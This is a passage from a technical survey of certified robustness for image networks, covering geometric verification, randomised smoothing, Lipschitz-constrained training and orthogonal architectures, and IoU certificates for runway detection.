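Raising α makes light pixels lighter and dark pixels darker. For a pixel with value 0.95, the true rate of change is 0.45/(1 − α)², which rises from 0.45 to 0.56 as α goes from 0 to 0.1. The DeepJ analysis bounds the rate between 0.40 and 0.62, because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of α as independent. For the same reason, it bounds the pixel's unclipped value at 1.05, although the true value only reaches 1 at the end of the range. The analysis must then allow for saturation over the whole range, which widens the bounds on the rate to between 0 and 0.62. Limiting α to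 0.04 would keep the computed value below 1, so the analysis would not have to allow for saturation.

In the example, two layers of tanh units follow. One of the two outputs changes at a rate between −0.01 and 0.19, so it changes by at most 0.019 over the range of α.

DeepJ also handles full networks. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with more than 62,000 neurons, its median time was 15 seconds for haze or contrast and under 1.4 minutes for rotation. Its bounds were up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from a baseline that multiplies the network's global Lipschitz constant by the disturbance's local one. This baseline is easy to beat because it ignores both the region and the direction of the change. An optional mode makes DeepJ's bounds sound under floating-point rounding and takes 2.8 to 4.1 times as long.

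### Rotation and interpolation

To compute a pixel of a rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back into the original image. The resulting point usually falls between four pixel centres, and *bilinear interpolation* averages their values, giving nearer pixels more weight. When the point crosses a row or column of pixel centres, the program switches to a different set of four, and the pixel value's rate of change with angle jumps. The corner of a 224 × 224 image is 158 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of one degree moves its sampling point by 2.75 pixels, across about two rows and two columns. As the angle changes, each pixel's value therefore follows a series of smooth curves joined at kinks, which occur at different angles for different pixels.

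Verification programs enclose this chain between two straight lines over a range of angles. On a smooth stretch of width w with second derivative c, the lines need a gap of up to cw²/8. A kink in the middle, where the slope changes by s, can widen the gap by as much as sw/4. Halving w cuts the curvature's contribution to a quarter and the kink's to a half, so splitting the range into enough pieces makes the lines fit closely despite the kinks.

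Sloping lines, as functions of the angle, also capture how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range of angles while its neighbour darkens from 0.8 to 0.2. The lines can follow both changes exactly. Separate intervals for the two pixels would also allow an image in which both are 0.8, which no angle produces.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG, the program by Balunović and colleagues, computes such lines accurately but slowly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a faster version, Super-DeepG, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. For each pixel and each piece of the range, it finds the lower line as follows:

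1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sampled angles, and find the line that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap. Some best line always touches a sample, so the program tries each sample in turn and obtains the slope from a formula. DeepG called a linear-programming solver for this step.
2. Compute an upper bound L on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
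3. Divide the piece into N equal parts and compute the gap at each midpoint. Within a part of width w, the gap can be smaller than at the midpoint by at most Lw/2. Lower the line by enough to cover the worst case.

The upper line works the same way. CROWN, or a variant that combines it with interval arithmetic, then propagates both lines through the network to bound the margin.

The third step makes the lines sound. For handwritten digits, L was at most 29 per radian. With pieces of 1° and N = 250, the allowance for changes between midpoints is about 0.001, a quarter of an 8-bit step. Unlike DeepJ, Super-DeepG bounds only the derivative of the disturbance and never computes a Jacobian of the network.

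The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The certified share is the proportion of images that the network provably classifies correctly over the whole range. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have two or three convolutional layers, and the TinyImageNet network has five. In every network, two fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers. The computation ran on a graphics processor.

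| Dataset | Disturbance | Accuracy | Certified share | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| MNIST | Shift, ±1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| MNIST | Scaling, ±2% | 100% | 99% | 0.06 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling, ±1% | 79% | 75% | 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Shearing, ±2% | 72% | 69% | 0.18 s |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation, ±5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s |
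| TinyImageNet | Scaling, ±2% | 59% | 36% | 4.34 s |
| TinyImageNet | Shearing, ±2% | 59% | 48% | 3.16 s |

The rotation results are the most impressive, because a 30° rotation moves a digit's strokes onto different pixels, far outside any pixel ball on which a network could be certified. The scaling results are less impressive, because a 1% change moves the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.16 pixels. On TinyImageNet, the network classifies 59 images correctly, but the program certifies only 18 of them for rotation. The study reports no attacks on the other 41, so the network may not be robust on those images, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it is.

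Cohen and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 526 times over DeepG. Part of this speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG cannot use a GPU and they ran it on a CPU.

Splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces helped more than tightening the bounds. With 6° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits, while PWL, a competing method that encloses the disturbed images more tightly, certified 91%. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98%.

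Super-DeepG also does much better than the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) on networks without special training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2023) introduced FGV together with a training method designed for it. FGV bounds each pixel with a separate interval and splits the rotation range into very narrow pieces to make up for the loose bounds. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with that method, FGV certified 63% of images for rotations of ±10°, and Super-DeepG matched it with pieces 62 times as wide. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV certified at most 23%. Narrower pieces should in principle keep improving the result, but the last ones tried were only 0.000002° wide. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so rounding may explain the plateau.

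Splitting parameter ranges soon becomes impractical when several disturbances occur together. Dividing the ranges of five parameters into 20 pieces each gives 3.2 million combinations. The CIFAR-10 rotation test took about 0.1 seconds per piece, and at that speed checking one image would take about three and a half days.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks too large for any of these programs, because it needs only their outputs. It replaces the network with a vote: classify many noisy copies of the image and return the most common class. Suppose the noise on each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to class A. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. As a function of the image, Φ⁻¹(p) has a slope of at most 1/σ everywhere, whatever the network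 is. Class A keeps its majority as long as p exceeds one half, so the vote's certified radius is

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is a slope certificate like the earlier ones, except that the noise supplies the bound and no one has to analyse the layers.

The probability p has to be estimated. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.62. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.95. Covering the brightening of 38.8 with 100,000 copies would require σ = 10. Noise at that level is ten times the full brightness range and would completely hide the picture.

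Putting the noise on the parameter solves this problem. If the copies differ only in a random brightness shift with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 of them agree, the vote is certified for shifts of up to 0.25. The argument requires two shifts in a row to equal one larger shift, which holds until pixels saturate. For rotation it holds only approximately, because interpolation makes an image rotated twice by 5° slightly different from one rotated once by 10°. A proof has to bound that difference separately.

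Smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which is why Cohen and colleagues reject it. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be invalid. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, that could mean an invalid certificate about every 33 seconds.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original network's answer on a single image. A vehicle that relied on it would have to run the vote in service. With 1,000 copies per frame and 30 frames a second, that means 30,000 evaluations a second.

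### Rain and darkness

There is no agreed formula for how rain changes an image. The effect depends on drop size, wind, exposure time, water on the lens and reflections from the road. One could train a generator to add rain to dry pictures and treat its controls as the disturbance parameters, but a proof would then cover only the pictures that the generator can produce. Evidence of robustness to real rain has to come from tests.

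Jiang, Shi and colleagues (*Perception Characteristics Distance*, 2025) tested detectors on the Virginia Smart Road, a track where towers produce artificial rain. A camera car recorded a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres. For each image, they multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They then modelled how the mean and spread of this score change with distance. The *perception characteristics distance* is the greatest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. The table shows this distance in metres for detecting the car, averaged over many thresholds and probabilities.

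| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR has the longest average detection distance on a clear day and by far the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP ranks last on the clear day and first on the rainy night. Performance in good conditions was therefore a poor predictor of performance in bad ones. The averages include very strict thresholds, so they are useful for comparing detectors but do not show how far away each one first detects the car.

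The test included no clear night, so it can't show how much of the loss at night is due to rain rather than darkness. The paper also reports the rainfall inconsistently, as 64 millimetres an hour in the main text and as 20 and 40 in the supplement. Small differences may be noise, since GLIP's distance for the dummy pedestrian was longer in daytime rain (34.5 metres) than on a clear day (27.4 metres). But a fall from 104.9 metres to 3.8 is far too large to be noise.

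A spectral norm is unlikely to predict such a loss, because going from day to rainy night is a large change in one particular direction. The slope along the disturbance is a more relevant score, and developers can compute it with one Jacobian-vector product wherever they have a formula for g′(κ). For rain, they could compare real images of the same scene in wet and dry weather.

### Striped patterns and stereo depth

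Some disturbances are ordinary features of the scene. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and estimates distance from the *disparity*, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two images. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, depth is inversely proportional to disparity:

z = bf/d

where b is the distance between the cameras, f is the focal length in pixels and d is the disparity. With b = 0.5 metres and f = 1,000 pixels, a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels.

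The system finds the disparity by searching for the shift at which the two images match best. Regular stripes match almost equally well when the shift is wrong by a whole stripe period. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this problem as a matching cost that repeats with the pattern. If the stripes on the car repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 5 and 15 fit nearly as well as the correct 10, and the car could appear to be 100 or 33 metres away.

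The Jacobian at one image can fail to reveal this danger. While the best match stays the same, a small change in the image moves its position only slightly, so the derivative is small. Once a rival match becomes even slightly better, the estimate jumps from 50 metres to 33. A matching algorithm that picks the best shift therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over a region that contains such a jump. A neural network may replace the jump with a steep slope. A sound bound over a region around the striped image would account for that slope if the region reached it, but the bound would not reveal the error if the network already strongly favoured the wrong match.

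A team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle made part of it appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi points out that such patterns also occur naturally, on fences for example, so no attacker is needed. The size and frequency of the errors are still unclear, because the September announcement gives no figures and the team will not present the study until November.

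Not every repeated pattern causes a large depth error. The university says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but in a *DepthVanish* test, simply repeating a pattern within a small patch gave an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) suggests this is because only the correct match lines up both ends of the patterned object. When both ends are visible, a network can use them to reject the wrong matches. *DepthVanish* concludes that an effective patch needs a more structured design than plain repetition.

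The Florida team's defences address the cause. For conventional algorithms, the team added a check that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns.

### From the simulated disturbance to the real one

A certificate for a range of parameters holds for the images that the formula produces, and real disturbances follow the formula only roughly. A simple fog model mixes every pixel with the same share of grey, but in real fog the share grows with distance. If fog halves the contrast of an object 50 metres away, an object at 10 metres keeps 87% of its contrast and one at 100 metres keeps 25%. The simple model would leave all three with the same percentage, so it would understate the fog's effect on the distant object, which is already the hardest to detect. A better formula could use a depth map of the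 scene and take the fog's density as its parameter, and the chain rule would still apply.

Image rotation has a similar limitation. When a camera rolls about its viewing axis, new parts of the scene enter at the corners of the image, but Super-DeepG's formula fills those corners with black. When the camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and reveal previously hidden surfaces. None of Super-DeepG's four transformations describes this, and the original image lacks the pixels needed to simulate it.

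One can allow for the mismatch by adding a pixel ball around every point of the curve. If the margin is at least M along the curve and its slope is at most L within distance ρ of the curve, the decision is safe for every image within that distance if M exceeds Lρ. To estimate ρ, a team could photograph the same scene in clear air and in fog, find the simulated fog density that fits best and measure the remaining difference. A difference of only 0.02 per value gives a 2-norm of 7.8 on a 224 × 224 image. That is 55 times the radius of 36/255, so the pixel certificates described earlier would be too small even for this correction.

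## Networks trained or built for small Jacobian bounds

A certified radius is at most the margin divided by a bound on the slope. For an ordinary network this bound is too high by many orders of magnitude, and a better bounding algorithm removes only a small part of the excess. The rest of the reduction has to come from changing how the network is trained or built. Developers can penalise the Jacobian at the training images, train on a sound bound for the region around each image, or build the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

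*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of training the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which has six convolutional and two fully connected layers. BCP in the table is an earlier method that trains on a mostly global bound. The attack and the certificates use a 2-norm radius of 36/255.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Layer norms | Local bound | Certified accuracy |
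|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 35.9% | 1,520,000,000 | 481,000,000 | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80.7% | 70.8% | 22,700 | 18,500 | 0% |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 11.35 | 11.08 | 51.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.7% | 64.8% | 7.89 | 6.68 | 54.3% |

With the local bound and the factor of √2, certifying a decision at this radius requires a margin of 96 million for the ordinary network, 3,700 for the adversarially trained one and 1.33 for the last network. The adversarially trained network withstands PGD on 70.8% of the images, so many of its decisions are probably robust, but the bound is far too loose to prove it. Direct verification with αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier that adds branch and bound to CROWN, certified none of the decisions of a similar adversarially trained network.

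### Penalising the Jacobian at training images

The method that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2019 adds a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm of J at each training image to the loss. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect this penalty with attacks. To first order, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by at most ε times the length of the loss gradient. By the chain rule, that length is at most K‖J‖_F, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the scores and is at most √2 for cross-entropy. Any number a satisfies a ≤ (1 + a²)/2, so

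εK‖J‖_F ≤ ½ε + ½εK²‖J‖_F²

The last term is Hoffman and colleagues' penalty with a particular weight. For attacks in the maximum norm, the same reasoning leads to a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of J's entries.

Squaring can make the penalty much too strong. For the example matrix with Frobenius norm 7.07, ε = 36/255 and K = √2, the left-hand side is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 7.13. Wu and Li therefore multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight, but the inequality can fail when the weight is below 1. The first-order expansion also leaves out the remainder, so the penalised loss only approximates an upper bound on the loss under attack. Their theorem limits how far the average penalised loss on new images can exceed the average on the training images, but it does not cover the worst perturbation of any particular image.

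Penalising the gradient of the loss is a weaker alternative because, as Wu and Li point out, that gradient is small whenever the loss is small, even if J is large. A confident network can therefore have a small loss gradient while being sensitive to its input, just as it can have a small Fisher score.

According to Wu and Li, Hoffman and colleagues obtained larger margins and a lower error under attack with the penalty than with an adversarial-training defence. But the penalty uses derivatives only at the training images, so certifying a network trained this way still requires a separate bound.

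### Training on a sound local bound

Huang and colleagues put such a bound into the training loss. For each training image, the program

1. computes an interval for the input of every ReLU over the region;
2. finds the units whose interval lies entirely at or below zero, so that their output stays at zero;
3. deletes the weights into and out of those units, which are a row of one weight matrix and a column of the next;
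4. multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the result is at most the product of the full layer norms. In the simplest version, training adds √2εL, where L is the local bound, to the score of every incorrect class before computing the loss. The loss can be low only if the margin exceeds √2εL, so training favours larger margins and smaller bounds.

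Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a learned threshold to make more units constant. A unit whose whole interval lies above its cap always outputs the cap, so the program can delete its weights too.

Their three-layer example has three inputs. The first two layers multiply the values by 3, 2 and 1 and apply ReLUs capped at 1, and the output adds up the three results. The layer norms are 3, 3 and √3, and their product is 9√3, or about 15.6. Take the input (1, −1, 0) and perturbations of length up to 0.1:

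| Path | First-layer input | First-layer output | Second-layer input | Second-layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third path can vary, and all its weights are 1, so the local bound is 1. This bound is exact because the output in the region is 1 + max(0, x₃).

Most of the reduction comes from the cap. With ordinary ReLUs, the first path would also vary, and the reduced norms of 3, 3 and √2 would give a bound of 12.7. The output would be 9x₁ + max(0, x₃), with a largest slope of 9.06. The cap lowers the largest slope to 1 by removing the network's response to x₁ in this region. Training therefore has to find caps that remove only responses the classifier doesn't need.

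The method removed more than 45% of the rows and columns on trained networks, but the local bound in the last row of the first table is only 15% below the product of the layer norms. Even so, the network in that row is 5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with BCP, and its certified accuracy is 3 points higher.

Computing norms for every image slows training. An epoch took 69.8 seconds, compared with 26.0 for BCP and 1,369 for CAP, a method based on linear relaxations. Certifying the whole test set afterwards took only 7 minutes on a network with four convolutional layers. Huang and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to have few undecided ReLUs and certified it with αβ-CROWN, which took about 150 GPU hours and proved 51.1% of the images robust.

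Soundness depends on how long the power iteration runs. Training on CIFAR-10 used two rounds per step, but convergence took 355 to 928 rounds on average, depending on the layer. Two rounds may be enough to guide training, but a certificate requires running the iteration to convergence.

### Replacing undecided ReLUs with straight lines

In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) tighten the bound by replacing some undecided ReLUs with linear functions whose slope and offset the network learns. They start from an adversarially trained network, select 15% of the units in each layer to replace, and continue adversarial training. For most layers, they prefer units that are undecided on many images and have wide intervals and large outgoing weights. An optional *slope loss* pushes the remaining undecided units towards being always on or always off.

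The table gives results for a small CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255 to each input value. αβ-CROWN certified the decisions on the first 1,000 test images.

| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Linear replacement with slope loss | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

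On a network with 17 million parameters, the method raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.9%. Methods that use bounds directly in training can still do better. On the small network, the best of these reached 58.3% certified accuracy and 71.0% accuracy, but it took 184 minutes to train, compared with 39 minutes for linear replacement without the slope loss.

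The theory behind the method contains an error. Replacing undecided ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 can raise the local Lipschitz constant, contrary to Han and Kim's second lemma. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but replacing each ReLU with its own input gives x − (−x) = 2x, whose constant is 2. In a network with one hidden layer, the replacement cannot raise an upper bound that lets every undecided slope range from 0 to 1, provided the new slope also lies in that range. The error does not affect the certified accuracies, because αβ-CROWN analyses the modified network.

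The choice of units seems to matter little on the small network. Selecting the units with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave a certified accuracy of 51.7%, a difference of three images.

### Layers that preserve length

The layer product is loose mainly because it uses the worst direction at every layer, the one that the layer amplifies most. An *orthogonal* matrix, a square matrix W with WᵀW = I, has no worst direction because all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects a perturbation without changing its length.

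A network is *1-Lipschitz* if its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. A chain of orthogonal layers and 1-Lipschitz activations has this property, so its certified radius is at least the margin divided by √2. Computing this bound takes one forward pass. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41.

The activation should also preserve the perturbation's length. An inactive ReLU removes its component of the perturbation, and these losses accumulate over many layers. *GroupSort*, which generalises MaxMin, sorts the values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the values, so if a network combines square orthogonal layers with MaxMin, the singular values of its Jacobian are all 1 wherever the network is differentiable. In Huang and colleagues' tests, which did not require orthogonal layers, certified accuracy was 60.7% with MaxMin and 54.3%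 with ReLU.

### Why ReLU layers cannot form an absolute value

ReLU networks have a more basic limitation: if every layer's norm is at most 1, they cannot represent some simple functions, such as |x|. Splittgerber traces this to a 2019 result by Huster and colleagues.

If such a network computed |x| on an interval around zero, its slope would be 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Every layer would then have to preserve the length of a small change in the input away from zero, because no later layer can lengthen a change that an earlier one has shortened.

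A ReLU network whose layers have norm at most 1 cannot compute |x| on an interval around 0. The first layer's values before the ReLUs change linearly with x. If a unit whose value changes with x were off at some point, its ReLU would remove that change, and the slope of the network's output would fall below 1 in magnitude there. Every such unit must therefore be on throughout the interval, so the first layer's output also changes linearly with x. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the network's output is a straight line, whereas |x| has a corner. The usual construction, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), needs two layers of norm √2, and scaling both down to norm 1 gives |x|/2.

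MaxMin removes the limitation. The first linear layer multiplies x by 1/√2 and −1/√2, and MaxMin sorts the two results. The second linear layer subtracts the smaller from the larger, which gives √2|x|, and divides by √2 to give |x|. Both linear layers have norm 1.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

An ordinary training step makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Many earlier designs therefore compute the matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, often with compute-intensive inversions or other decompositions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. This factor is orthogonal, so the product is too.

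To save time, Hu and colleagues replace exp(A) with I + A + ½A² when A is small enough. This stretches some directions by up to two parts in ten million per step at their threshold. These errors never shrink a direction, so over many steps they could push a layer's norm above 1. Once per epoch, they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. They also train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits, so a strict certificate would need to check the final norms at higher precision.

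LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

The results, published in January 2026, include a comparison with BRONet, a 2025 convolutional network with orthogonal layers. "Generated images" means that training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

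| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

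At 36/255, these results are far above the 52.09% that Entesari and colleagues reached with curvature bounds. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, several times the gain from switching to a LipNeXt of about the same size.

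On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet is an older design that limits layer norms through power iteration.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
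| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt gains 3 points at radius 36/255 over BRONet trained without generated images. The gain over BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point, and LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. The improvement at radius 1 is clearer, but it is over a much smaller and older network. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

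These networks are much less accurate than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have exceeded 80% for years. The best network in the table reaches 57.0%, and training for radius 1 lowers that to 41.0%. Limiting the slope does not make this loss inevitable. If each class's score is minus the distance from the input to the nearest training image of that class, each score has a slope of at most 1. The classifier then labels every training image correctly, with a certified radius of half the distance to the nearest image of another class. But comparing pixels recognises new images poorly, and it remains difficult to find a 1-Lipschitz network that also generalises well.

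### Adapting a certified network to scalp photographs

Medical datasets are often too small to train a certified network from scratch, and adapting one trained on everyday photographs can weaken its guarantee. For example, LoRA, a popular adaptation method, adds a trained low-rank matrix to each weight matrix, and the norm of the sum can be as large as the sum of the two norms.

The company EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste tried an adapter that preserves a network's Lipschitz bound, according to the company's announcement in Business News This Week. The adapter consists of rotations that each mix two values by a trainable angle. The bound stays the same for every choice of angles because the adapter is always orthogonal. For a layer 2,048 values wide, 11 rounds of 1,024 rotations are enough to connect every input with every output. This takes 11,264 angles, compared with about 4.2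 million entries in a full matrix.

The team adapted a BRONet trained on ImageNet to magnified photographs of the scalp. One task was to diagnose hair loss, with images from 143 patients, and the other was to judge how active the disease alopecia areata is, with images from 57. The announcement gives these results for diagnosis:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct and certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
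|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

The adapter is 2.1 points less accurate than full fine-tuning but certifies far more images. The announcement does not include the accuracy of an ordinary, uncertified classifier, so the total accuracy lost in exchange for the guarantee is unknown. It is also unclear whether full fine-tuning kept BRONet's layers orthogonal, which would have made the comparison fairer.

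The samples are small, and the announcement gives neither the number of test images nor any error margins. With 100 independent test images, the standard error of the 63.8% would be about 5 points, so a gap of 28 points would be hard to explain by chance. But photographs of the same patient are not independent. The company lists patient-level validation as a next step, so photographs of the same person may have appeared in both training and testing, which would inflate the accuracies. The proofs do not depend on how the team split the images between training and testing.

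The certified region is also much smaller than the disturbances the announcement gives as motivation: a slight rotation, a second photograph of the same area, and recompression. Changing every pixel value by even one 8-bit step moves a photograph outside the region.

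## Detection, pose estimation, control loops and safety standards

A landing aircraft needs to locate the runway, so a proof that an image keeps the label "runway" is of little use if the predicted box can shift onto the grass. For boxes, keypoints and poses, a certificate has to bound how far the predicted values move. Later processing can amplify a small change in these values or turn it into a discontinuous one.

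### From coordinate bounds to overlap

A detector outputs each box as the positions of its left, bottom, right and top edges. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) bound the IoU in two steps. They first use a verification program such as CROWN to compute an interval for each edge of the predicted box over the input region. They then find the lowest IoU that the four intervals allow. A Jacobian bound over the region could also supply these intervals.

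This second step is exact because moving one edge towards its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves at most 16 boxes to compare. If the intervals for the left and right edges overlap, the box can have zero area and the bound is zero.

Suppose the true box is 10 pixels square and each predicted edge may be off by one pixel. The worst case is a box with all four edges one pixel too far in, which has an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64. Plain interval arithmetic gives a much lower bound because it combines the smallest shared area, 64, with the largest predicted area, 144, although no single box has both. The union is then 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, and the bound is 64/180 ≈ 0.36. At the common threshold of 0.5, only the exact calculation certifies the box.

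The team tested the method on synthetic images of the runway at Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The images were 256 × 256 pixels, and a small convolutional network predicted one box for each. The table gives the share of boxes with a proven IoU of at least 0.5 when CROWN is used for the first step.

| Disturbance | Size | Plain interval arithmetic | Exact overlap bound |
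|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Independent noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact bound takes negligible time compared with CROWN, so there is no reason to use the plain bound. But the disturbances are tiny. Noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one 8-bit step, so a region of that size contains no other image that an 8-bit camera could deliver directly, although resizing a larger photograph can produce differences this small. The samples are also small. The noise and brightness percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 images and the contrast percentages with 97, although the study describes a selection of 40.

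Distant runways were the hardest to certify. In one approach sequence, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 while the aircraft was still far away. Box size probably explains much of this, because one-pixel errors reduce the IoU of a 10-pixel box to 0.64 but that of a 100-pixel box only to 0.96.

A complete landing system would pass the detected box to a second network, which finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. Cohen and colleagues combine their results with an earlier verification of such a network by taking the smaller of the disturbances permitted at the two stages. For noise, this reduces the disturbance size at which every image passes from 0.0002 to 0.00000001. They call the combination naive, and it is incomplete because neither proof covers the shift in the crop when the first network's box moves.

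### Jumps from selecting and suppressing boxes

Most detectors propose many boxes and then discard nearly all of them. In *non-maximum suppression*, the software keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Suppose two boxes around the same car have confidences of 0.81 and 0.80 and an IoU of 0.6. A tiny change in the image can reverse their order, so that the software reports the other box. Suppression can also delete the box around a real object. If two pedestrians walk close together and the IoU of their boxes rises from 0.49 to 0.51, software with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one pedestrian's box.

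The Jacobian of the reported coordinates does not predict either event, because it describes only the currently selected box, not the runner-up. As in stereo matching, the output has no finite Lipschitz constant where it jumps. The Clarke Jacobian cannot be used there either, because it requires a function that is Lipschitz near the point.

A certificate can treat each of these choices as a margin, such as the winner's confidence minus a rival's, or the suppression threshold minus the IoU of two boxes. If a program proves that no margin changes sign in the region, the same boxes survive and the coordinate bounds apply. If several boxes might win, the program can take the lowest IoU among them. Cohen and colleagues assume that the same box always has the highest confidence, which is necessarily true for a network with one box, and leave suppression to future work.

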